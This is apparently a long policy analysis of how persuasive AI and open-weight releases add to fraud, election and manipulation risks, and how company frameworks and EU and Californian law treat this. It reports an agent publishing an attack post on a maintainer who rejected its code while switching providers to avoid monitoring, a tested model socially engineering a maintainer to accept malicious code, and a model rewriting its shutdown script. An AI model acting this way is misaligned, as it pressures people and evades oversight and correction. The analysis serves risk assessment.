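Secrecy probably doesn't explain the difference. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of a conversation with AI reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Among participants who had been told that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than in the standard conversation. The effect was much smaller when the AI had to argue without facts. An overt conversation may give the AI more room to present its evidence than a passing remark in a chat about something else. If so, telling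 people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them would give them little protection once they had started talking to it.

The 21-point effect would also shrink with time. If it faded as quickly as the effects in the British experiments, about 8 points would remain after a month and 3 after most of a year. That is still more than the effect of stealth, but the gap would be much narrower than in the headline figures.

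### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns tried AI persuasion on real voters in 2026. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports that a person usually wrote and sent the first text, and the AI took over if the recipient replied. Vector Political, one of the companies selling this service, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

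The company's Marty Santalucia said that 5–10% of people responded and that 10–20% of those exchanged ten or more texts, which works out to 0.5–2% of all recipients. Other figures are similar or lower. CMOtech US, a trade publication, reported vendors' figures for a campaign in which nearly 71,000 texts had a response rate of 2% and brought in 115 donations, about one for every 620 texts. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

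Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses campaign figures to argue that success in experiments has not carried over to politics. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, so Tadepalli would have expected a late swing towards them if AI had been changing many minds. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

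Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. A canvasser on a doorstep has none of these advantages. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them.

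The cost of persuading voters supports this view. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* treats reaching a voter and convincing one as separate problems. Simon cites its estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful to a campaign but not transformative, because AI makes the conversation almost free but the campaign still has to pay to reach voters who will listen.

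The election results are weaker evidence than the response rates. Most of the money went on advertisements made with AI's help, which viewers could not talk to, so their failure is little evidence about the effects of conversation. A swing from AI texting would also have been too small to detect. If a campaign texted every voter and 1% of them had a conversation with a 21-point effect, support would rise by about 0.2 points, far less than a polling error of four points. The absence of a visible swing is therefore consistent with few people talking to the chatbots, but it cannot show whether the chatbots persuaded those who did.

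Open release seems to have contributed little to this use. Some vendors let campaigns run their own models, but neither NPR nor CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns depended on open weights. A lawful campaign can rent a hosted model, and the best hosted models perform better than the open ones. Downloaded weights would matter more to a campaign that hosted services had refused, or to one that wanted to ignore disclosure rules such as those in California and North Dakota, which require the first message to say that the voter is dealing with a virtual assistant.

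### Where attention is easier to get

The argument about attention applies mainly to people who receive unsolicited political messages. People who consult a chatbot are already paying attention to it. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans turned to AI for information about the elections, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

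This is a good reply to Simon, but it applies more to companies with popular chatbots than to people who download weights. Someone who builds a slanted chatbot from an open model still has to attract users. The field experiment also suggests that a slant would have a small effect on each user, at least on topics they rarely raise. Someone who asks a chatbot directly how to vote may be easier to influence.

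Campaigns are also still learning to use the technology. Convos, another texting company, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, personally opposes AI but adopted AI texting, a decision Parsi called probably the most complicated of the campaign, according to CBS News. Results from a first season may underestimate what experienced users will achieve, but voters may also learn to ignore AI texts. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it.

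A more ambitious reply is that an AI doesn't have to rely on a single conversation. A contributor to the online forum discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argued that an AI could target a person, their close allies and their social media feed together, so that the person heard the same claim from everyone they trusted. The discussion concerns AI systems pursuing their own goals, but a person running many copies of an open model could try the same thing. An experiment with one conversation can't measure this effect. An attacker would still need convincing accounts and access to each of these people. Hackenburg and colleagues expect this to become harder as platforms tighten their identity checks.

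The bargaining agent is a clearer exception. A supplier answers a hospital's buyer because it wants the contract, and it will usually keep answering for weeks. Attention is hardly a limit in a negotiation, so the low response rates in politics offer little reassurance about an agent that misleads suppliers. If an agent's normal work is talking to people who can't easily ignore it, a lab should not subtract most of the measured effect on the grounds that people ignore chatbots.

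### Fraud

Fraud can succeed by persuading far fewer people than an election campaign needs to. If one stranger in 500 replies to a message and one in 100 of those eventually pays, a million messages still produce 20 victims.

Most of the work in romance fraud is conversation. For "Love, Lies, and Language Models" (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and five scam victims. Workers in these operations, many of them trafficked, spend weeks befriending someone by text before pressing them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. The researchers found that scam organisations already used language models widely, and that 87% of the labour consisted of systematic conversational tasks that AI could take over.

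They also ran a week-long experiment in which participants did not know whether they were texting with a person or an AI agent. Participants trusted the AI more than the human operators, and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the humans. The experiment was small, and researchers could not ask participants to hand over their savings, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate how often a real scam would succeed. But the experiment did test persuasion over several days, while most of the studies of political persuasion tested a single conversation between strangers.

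The main danger may be volume rather than greater persuasiveness. Suppose a fraud ring has 50 workers who can each manage 20 conversations, and 1% of the targets lose £5,000 each. The ring takes £50,000 from 1,000 conversations. If software manages 10,000 conversations and is no more persuasive than the workers, the ring takes £500,000. A persuasion test would show no difference between the software and the workers, even though the harm is ten times greater.

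The contribution of open weights to this is less clear. Gressel and colleagues found that popular safety filters detected none of the romance-scam dialogues, presumably because most of the messages look like ordinary affection. If filters on a hosted service can't recognise the scam, a fraudster gains little by escaping them. But when fraudsters run the model themselves, no provider can notice a hundred accounts telling the same story and close them all. The interviews also don't show how many victims would have escaped if the scammers had had only hosted AI, or none.

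Like the bargaining agent, an open model that a fraud ring can already download may be able to manage 10,000 friendly conversations. The agent would help the ring more than the open model if only the agent could keep a story consistent for weeks. A test would have to last weeks to reveal this difference.

### Pressure on one person

An agent can also cause harm by targeting one person. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent because the project wanted a person to take responsibility for such contributions. The agent researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent didn't need to talk to Shambaugh, because the post was meant for anyone who might search for Shambaugh's name.

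The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer and act online with little supervision. The software around the model was openly released, but not necessarily the model itself. The person who had set up the agent later anonymously denied ordering the post, and said the agent switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. Access to hosted models was therefore enough to carry out the attack, and the providers' ability to monitor them did not prevent it.

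One such attack doesn't show that agents often behave this way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes monitoring OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concludes that taking part may not have made them less safe. The pressure on Shambaugh failed, since Matplotlib did not accept the code. But the attack required almost nothing from the operator, and a person with less support might have given in.

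AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a related case from the institute's own testing. A model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that open weights played a part. The attempt happened during a supervised test, where somebody could notice it.

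Both agents seem to have used persuasion to finish a technical task. A lab that tests its bargaining agent only when someone has told it to persuade people would miss this behaviour. The lab should also give the agent a task that a person is blocking and see what it does to that person. The agent might, for example, threaten to post bad reviews of a supplier that refuses a discount.

### Influence operations with their own models

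Open weights have contributed most clearly to covert political campaigns. In September 2025 Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, reported that a Russian network called CopyCop was running uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 on its own machines to write articles for fake news websites. The network had created at least 200 new sites since March. By running the models itself, CopyCop avoided relying on Western AI companies, which could have refused its requests or closed its accounts.

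Open release thus gave CopyCop independence and privacy, but that doesn't show that its articles changed many minds. Readers also could not argue with the articles, and in experiments AI persuades best through conversation. In the levers study, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a static message it had written, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. Llama 3 was already good enough to write fake news in 2024, so a more persuasive bargaining agent might add little to an operation that mainly needs large amounts of text.

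Tadepalli doubts that such influence operations achieve much. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

People misled by an influence operation may not pass on its claims. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post after talking to an AI about a conspiracy theory. Conversations that argued against the theory greatly improved the posts, while those that promoted it increased belief but had little effect on the posts. If people behave the same way on real social media, an operation has to reach most of its victims directly.

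OpenAI's reports, however, cover only operations that used its own service and that it caught, so a competent group running a private model would not appear in them. AISI lists other reported uses of AI, including by state-linked workers to invent identities and get jobs at Western companies, and by extremists to expand their recruitment. Two of its three examples link to reports from Google and OpenAI, which can see far more of what happens on their own services than on private machines. In late 2025, open models processed about a third of the text on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models. Some misuse of open models is therefore likely, and public reports probably undercount it.

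### Estimating what a release adds

In all these cases, the lab needs to know what would have happened without its release. Zhang warns that estimates of this marginal risk can mislead because a baseline is often hard to agree on. For a lawful campaign, the baseline might be the best hosted model. For a fraudster whom hosted services have banned, it might be the best open model, and for a group without a programmer, it might be no AI at all.

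A simple estimate for political influence can be written as

added changes = *N* × (*s*₁ × *e*₁ − *s*₀ × *e*₀)

Here *N* is the number of people a campaign contacts, *s* is the share who hold a full conversation, and *e* is the effect of that conversation on a yes-or-no answer. The subscript 1 refers to the agent and 0 to the existing model.

Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000,000 people, 2% of them hold an overt conversation, and the agent has the 21-point effect found in the field experiment. Then 20,000 people talk to it, and 4,200 more of them give the answer the campaign wants. An existing open model with an 18-point effect would have changed 3,600 answers, so the release adds 600. The 2% is the top of Vector Political's range, and the 18 points are an assumption that the lab would replace with its own test of the reference model.

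The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Changed answers with the agent | With the existing model | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 4,200 | 3,600 | 600 |
| Only 0.5% of people talk to either model | 1,050 | 900 | 150 |
| 10% of people talk to either model | 21,000 | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| The existing model has an effect of 20 points | 4,200 | 4,000 | 200 |
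| The existing model has an effect of 15 points | 4,200 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 40% of the effect remains, as after about a month | 1,680 | 1,440 | 240 |
| 15% of the effect remains, as after most of a year | 630 | 540 | 90 |
| The agent gets 3% of people to talk, the existing model 2% | 6,300 | 3,600 | 2,700 |

The share of contacted people who talk to the agent matters most. Raising it by one percentage point changes 2,100 more answers, while making the agent one point more persuasive changes only 200 more. The share is also less certain than the agent's persuasiveness, since the response figures from 2026 imply anything from about 0.2% to 2% for a long conversation. Laboratory tests usually don't measure it because researchers pay every participant to talk.

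A lab can reduce this uncertainty fairly cheaply by sending harmless invitations from its agent and from the reference model, then recording how many people reply and how long they continue without payment. In the levers study, participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven. This suggests that a capable model can hold people's interest once they have started, although these people had signed up for a study.

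The 3-point gap between the models is also uncertain. With a margin of error of 2 points, the release might add as few as 200 changed answers or as many as 1,000. A lab that reported only the estimate of 600 would overstate the precision of its test.

Even 3,000 changed answers would change the result only of a close election. If the original 600 people all voted, and had all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would shift by 1,200 votes in a million, or 0.12 percentage points. Opposing campaigns could also use the same agent, which would cancel some of the effect. Fraud has no such offset, because no rival campaign is trying to persuade the victim not to pay.

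By the same arithmetic, someone who controlled a chatbot with a million users and covertly moved all of them by an average of 1 point would change 10,000 answers, more than twice as many as the overt campaign. The field experiment shows that stealth has a weak effect per person, but a very large audience could make up for that. This worry applies much more to the few companies that already have such an audience than to people who download weights.

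### When small additions accumulate

Wallace and colleagues warned when they tested gpt-oss that releases that each add little can together add a lot. Suppose the best open model has an effect of 6 points, and five labs then publish models in turn with effects of 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 points. With 20,000 conversations, each lab can correctly report that its release changes only 600 more answers than the previous model. None of these reports would include the combined increase of 3,000 changed answers.

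The usual reply is that a lab should judge the consequences of its own choice. If four other labs will publish anyway, a lab that withholds its agent prevents at most 600 changed answers, and only for the months until another open model matches it. Withholding the agent would protect people in an election held during those months but do little for a later one. The full effects of successive models also should not be added together, because a campaign that adopts a better model normally stops using the old one.

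This reply is right about what a single lab can prevent, but it doesn't justify ignoring the total. Election officials, banks and platforms can use the total to see how much persuasion they will have to cope with. It also shows what several labs could prevent by agreeing on a limit, even if none could prevent it alone. A lab that keeps a fixed older model in its comparisons can report both the total and its own addition.

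A small improvement can also matter more than the calculation suggests if it makes a new kind of crime profitable. Suppose it costs a fraudster £10 to find a target and hold a conversation, and each victim loses £1,000. The fraudster loses an average of £1 per conversation if 0.9% of targets pay, but makes a £1 profit if 1.1% do. A slightly better model could then lead to thousands of scams that nobody would otherwise have attempted. A lab should therefore ask fraud investigators roughly what success rates make such scams profitable, and treat a small improvement near one of those thresholds as a large addition to risk.

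## What company policies and the law require

After a lab estimates how much its bargaining agent would add to fraud or covert campaigning, its own policy and the law determine whether that estimate can stop a release. Most leading developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangers they test for and the results that would make them add protections or hold a model back. If a framework does not list persuasion, it does not commit the developer to any particular response to a worrying result.

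### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In late 2023, OpenAI included persuasion among the risks tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded each risk from low to critical. A model would be critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). It rated GPT-4o as medium for persuasion in 2024, so a rating one level higher would have blocked the model's release.

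OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
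- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

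Severity is the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. A fraud ring that took $5,000 from each victim would need 40 million victims to cause $200 billion of damage. The other criteria are easier to meet, because interviews with scam workers have shown a plausible route to harm, researchers can measure persuasion in experiments, software can run far more conversations than a ring could afford to staff, and victims often never recover their money. The exclusion therefore follows mainly from OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which even a disastrous $50 billion in fraud losses would not reach.

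The wider changes split safety experts, and Fortune reported that some praised the clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks that it studies but does not yet track. Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion calls for a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its part. The objection is strong because OpenAI created research categories partly for abilities that it could not yet measure rigorously, which fairly described persuasion in April 2025.

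The measures OpenAI uses instead of tracking persuasion also depend on it hosting the model. It can close the account of a campaign that breaks its rules, but it cannot see who is running gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released four months after its framework. The framework calls for fine-tuning a model during tests if its weights will be released, but only for tracked risks, so the worst-case test of gpt-oss left out persuasion.

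Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's policies because of regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company defines three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It believes monitoring after deployment may address manipulation better than testing a model beforehand.

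That view is reasonable for a hosted model, because misuse may be visible only in patterns across many accounts. But for an open-weight model, testing before release is the only chance to find the problem. A lab that followed OpenAI's approach would have almost no guidance on manipulation when deciding whether to publish weights.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability level

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. DeepMind uses this term for an ability that may create a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Before launching a model that reaches such a level, DeepMind reviews a detailed argument that the risk is manageable.

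The level applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur over the course of interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale". Even if the bargaining agent moved hospital managers' opinions by 15 points in an experiment, DeepMind would still have to judge whether hospital purchasing was a high-stakes context and how much harm would follow.

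DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this ability, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described the level as exploratory and said it had used the evaluations on Gemini 3 Pro. The definition includes no numerical threshold, so an outsider cannot tell from the experiments described earlier how close the model came to the critical level.

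Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, continues to cover harmful manipulation and adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to catch less extreme risks sooner. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed these levels but criticised the thin section on governance and the continued reliance on the company's own judgment. That reliance matters more for manipulation than for biology, because the critical level for manipulation depends on words such as "substantially" and "severe".

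When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other labs had never included it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its policy at the time but considered it too poorly understood to make a commitment, and Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral later signed a European code of practice that requires them to assess manipulation, but Meta refused to sign it.

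### DeepSeek's policy for open weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy is especially relevant because DeepSeek normally publishes its models' weights and because it covers harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and treated how to release each model as the main question.

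DeepSeek now approves hosted access and open-weight release separately, so a model cleared for its website is not automatically cleared for download. In each area of risk, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that testers ask the second question because a model able to deceive people may rarely do so.

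For a hosted model, the protections include filters on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek also runs tests without these filters on every model it considers for open release. Protections can make a large difference. In Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without guardrails and 12% with them.

Removing the filters is still a milder test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because OpenAI also trained the model to stop refusing requests. A lab that adopts DeepSeek's policy should add that step.

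DeepSeek compares each candidate model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading hosted models. It compares them separately in each area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model with a mediocre overall score can still rank in the top tier for manipulation.

| Tier | Candidate's position in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
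|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Also a red-line analysis, strict protections, consideration of staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading hosted models | Also a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

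A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. ChinaTechNews reports that the red-line categories come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits.

In handling its test results, DeepSeek gives priority at L2 to protections that still work after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). For each harm, it records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty, the marginal contribution of the release and the cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution could reveal a series of small additions.

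DeepSeek will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports. Removing a model's ability to persuade is much less practical than removing its knowledge of a particular toxin.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The people who test models work independently of those who manage releases, but company staff make the final decision.

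Each model's documentation will include a public statement that summarises the results and gives the reasons for release. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin, which is the evidence a sceptic would most want to see for an L3 model. 刘 observes that it is uncertain how strictly companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

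### The bargaining agent in DeepSeek's tiers

Suppose the lab with the bargaining agent adopts DeepSeek's tiers. It removes the agent's guardrails, trains away its refusals and runs three manipulation tests with paid participants. It matches the preparation of the reference models to the agent's as closely as it can. The numbers below are invented.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Agent | Best hosted model | Agent's tier |
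|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in buyers' opinions after a one-sided argument | 13 points | 12 points | 18 points | L1 |
| Buyers who accept a worse price after the model invents a rival offer | 22% | 30% | 34% | L2 |
| Members who leave a buying group after the model spreads a false rumour | 10% | 18% | 16% | L3 |

The first test alone would allow the lab to publish the weights after ordinary checks, but the third would allow it only with a documented safety margin. Averaging the three results would hide the agent's ability to break up coalitions, so the lab should base its decision on the most worrying result and treat the agent as L3.

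The L1 result is also uncertain. With 700 people per model, the margin of error on the one-point gap is about two points, so the agent may be level with the open-weight model or ahead of it, either of which would put it in L2. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is a sensible rule for such cases.

If the agent had been rated L2 overall, the lab would have looked for protections that still work after release. It might have kept customers' price limits and transcripts of successful scams out of the training data. It could also have started with gated access for a few hospitals and outside testers, so the committee could have seen the agent in use before deciding whether to publish the weights.

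At L3, the lab has to state its red line, which could be the point at which the agent would make a new kind of scam profitable. In the earlier example, a scam broke even if 1% of targets paid. Suppose fraud investigators study the agent's results and estimate that 0.6% would pay, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 0.8%.

Outsiders can keep improving the weights after release, so the apparent margin of 0.4 percentage points, or 0.2 at the top of the range, may not last. If they raised the success rate by half, the central estimate would become 0.9% and the top of the range would become 1.2%, which is over the limit. The lab should not publish the weights on this evidence. It could still approve the agent for hosted access, where it can watch for scams and withdraw the service.

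### When rivals set the threshold

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose an agent scores 15 points on the opinion test, while the best open-weight model scores 13 and the best hosted model scores 18. This puts the agent in L2. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 16, the agent drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though it is as persuasive as before.

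Reasoning about marginal risk partly supports this result, because withholding a weaker persuader protects few people once they can download a stronger one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but it sets stricter conditions than DeepSeek's scheme, in which a rival's release is enough to lower the tier. OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

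Such changes can happen quickly. When Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a prominent coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). If an open-weight model took the lead in manipulation the same way, L2 would be empty, because any model weaker than the new leader would be L1 and any model that matched it would be L3. A single careless release could exempt most later models from the stricter checks.

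L1 models can still add to the harm. One may be cheaper to run than the open-weight leader, more fluent in Polish, or more likely to lie when asked. A fraudster with no programmer may get more from a mediocre persuader that complies than from an excellent one that refuses. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. It reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions.

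The policy requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. DeepSeek could still block an L1 model if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, and it might notice a gradual increase from its record of cumulative contributions. A lab that copies the scheme should run the analysis at every tier and include the same older model in every comparison.

A relative threshold also needs a measure that ranks models reliably, and no measure of manipulation has been shown to do so. In the Shanghai laboratory's experiments, GPT-4o ranked very differently with human listeners than with AI listeners, which suggests that the choice of listener could move a candidate up or down a tier. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the test that gives the lower tier, so it should choose its tests before it sees any results.

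A lab can't freely retrain a competitor's hosted model, so when it uses one as a reference, it may mistake a refusal to manipulate for an inability to do so, as may have happened with GPT-5.2 in the Shanghai tests. A reference score that is too low pushes the candidate into L3, which is at least an error on the side of caution. But testing the candidate without training away its own refusals makes a dangerous model look like L1.

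### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets them. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition clearly covers a covert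 election campaign or pressure on a minister, but it less clearly covers a scam aimed at a few thousand lonely people.

A company can sign the Code without having a usable threshold for manipulation. OpenAI signed it, and Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company had explained how its safety work matched the Code as enforcement approached. But the framework OpenAI publishes for this purpose has no tiers for manipulation.

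The Act has a limited exemption for open-source models. A provider that publishes a model under a free licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, need not prepare the technical documentation that regulators and companies building on the model would otherwise receive. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the provider of a very large open-weight model has the same duty to assess manipulation as the provider of a hosted one.

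Small models can be persuasive without reaching the threshold. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

That is about 7% of the threshold, yet this small model matched a version of GPT-4o in persuasiveness with the help of a reward model. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but until it does, the provider has no duty under these rules to test for manipulation.

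The lab's legal duties may also depend on how it built the bargaining agent. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training an open-weight model to bargain would probably take far less. The lab could therefore make the model much better at manipulation without becoming responsible for assessing its systemic risk.

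Whatever a model's size or licence, the Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could apply to a company that sells an agent designed to trick pensioners into bad investments. It is less likely to apply to a general bargaining agent that some people use for fraud, though those people are already breaking other laws.

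Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million.

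A fine may deter a careless release, but a recall does little once the weights are public. For open-weight models, the duty to assess the risk of manipulation before release therefore matters more than any power to intervene afterwards, so a vague assessment is a serious weakness.

### American commitments and California's law

American commitments have given persuasion less attention. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would test their models for biological and cyber risks and for broader effects on society, and develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images. The commitments set no threshold for persuasion.

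California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is more demanding because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. However, it focuses on catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its framework under this law, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A scam that took $5,000 from each victim would need 200,000 victims to reach $1 billion, and a prosecutor would have to show that all the losses came from one incident.

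An agent acting on its own might qualify more easily, because OpenAI's framework counts autonomous conduct as a loss of control if it would be extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that threatened suppliers with false reviews without being told to might fit that description. If a user ordered the same threats, they would not be autonomous, even though the harm to the suppliers would be the same.

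California's law gives outsiders a way to hold a company to its promises. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California applies the law matters for AI governance around the world. But a watchdog can only point to a broken promise if the company made a definite one. OpenAI has promised little about manipulation beyond further research and monitoring, so it could publish the weights of a highly persuasive model without clearly breaking its own framework.

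## Weighing openness and choosing a form of release

If neither the lab's own policy nor the law stops it from publishing the bargaining agent's weights, it still has to decide whether publication would do more good than harm, and whether a more limited release would bring most of the good at less risk. American companies argued over open weights in general in the summer of 2026 but said little about persuasion, and some of their arguments apply to it better than others.

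### The dispute of July 2026

The dispute began after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and some American officials considered restricting such models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had 25 original signers, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers control over their own data and let outsiders find flaws. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release, but thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

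By early August, 235 companies had signed the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI was among them, although Axios had described it as Anthropic's ally against open models two days before the letter (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout. In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, chief executive Dario Amodei opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The proposed tests cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, with no mention of persuasion.

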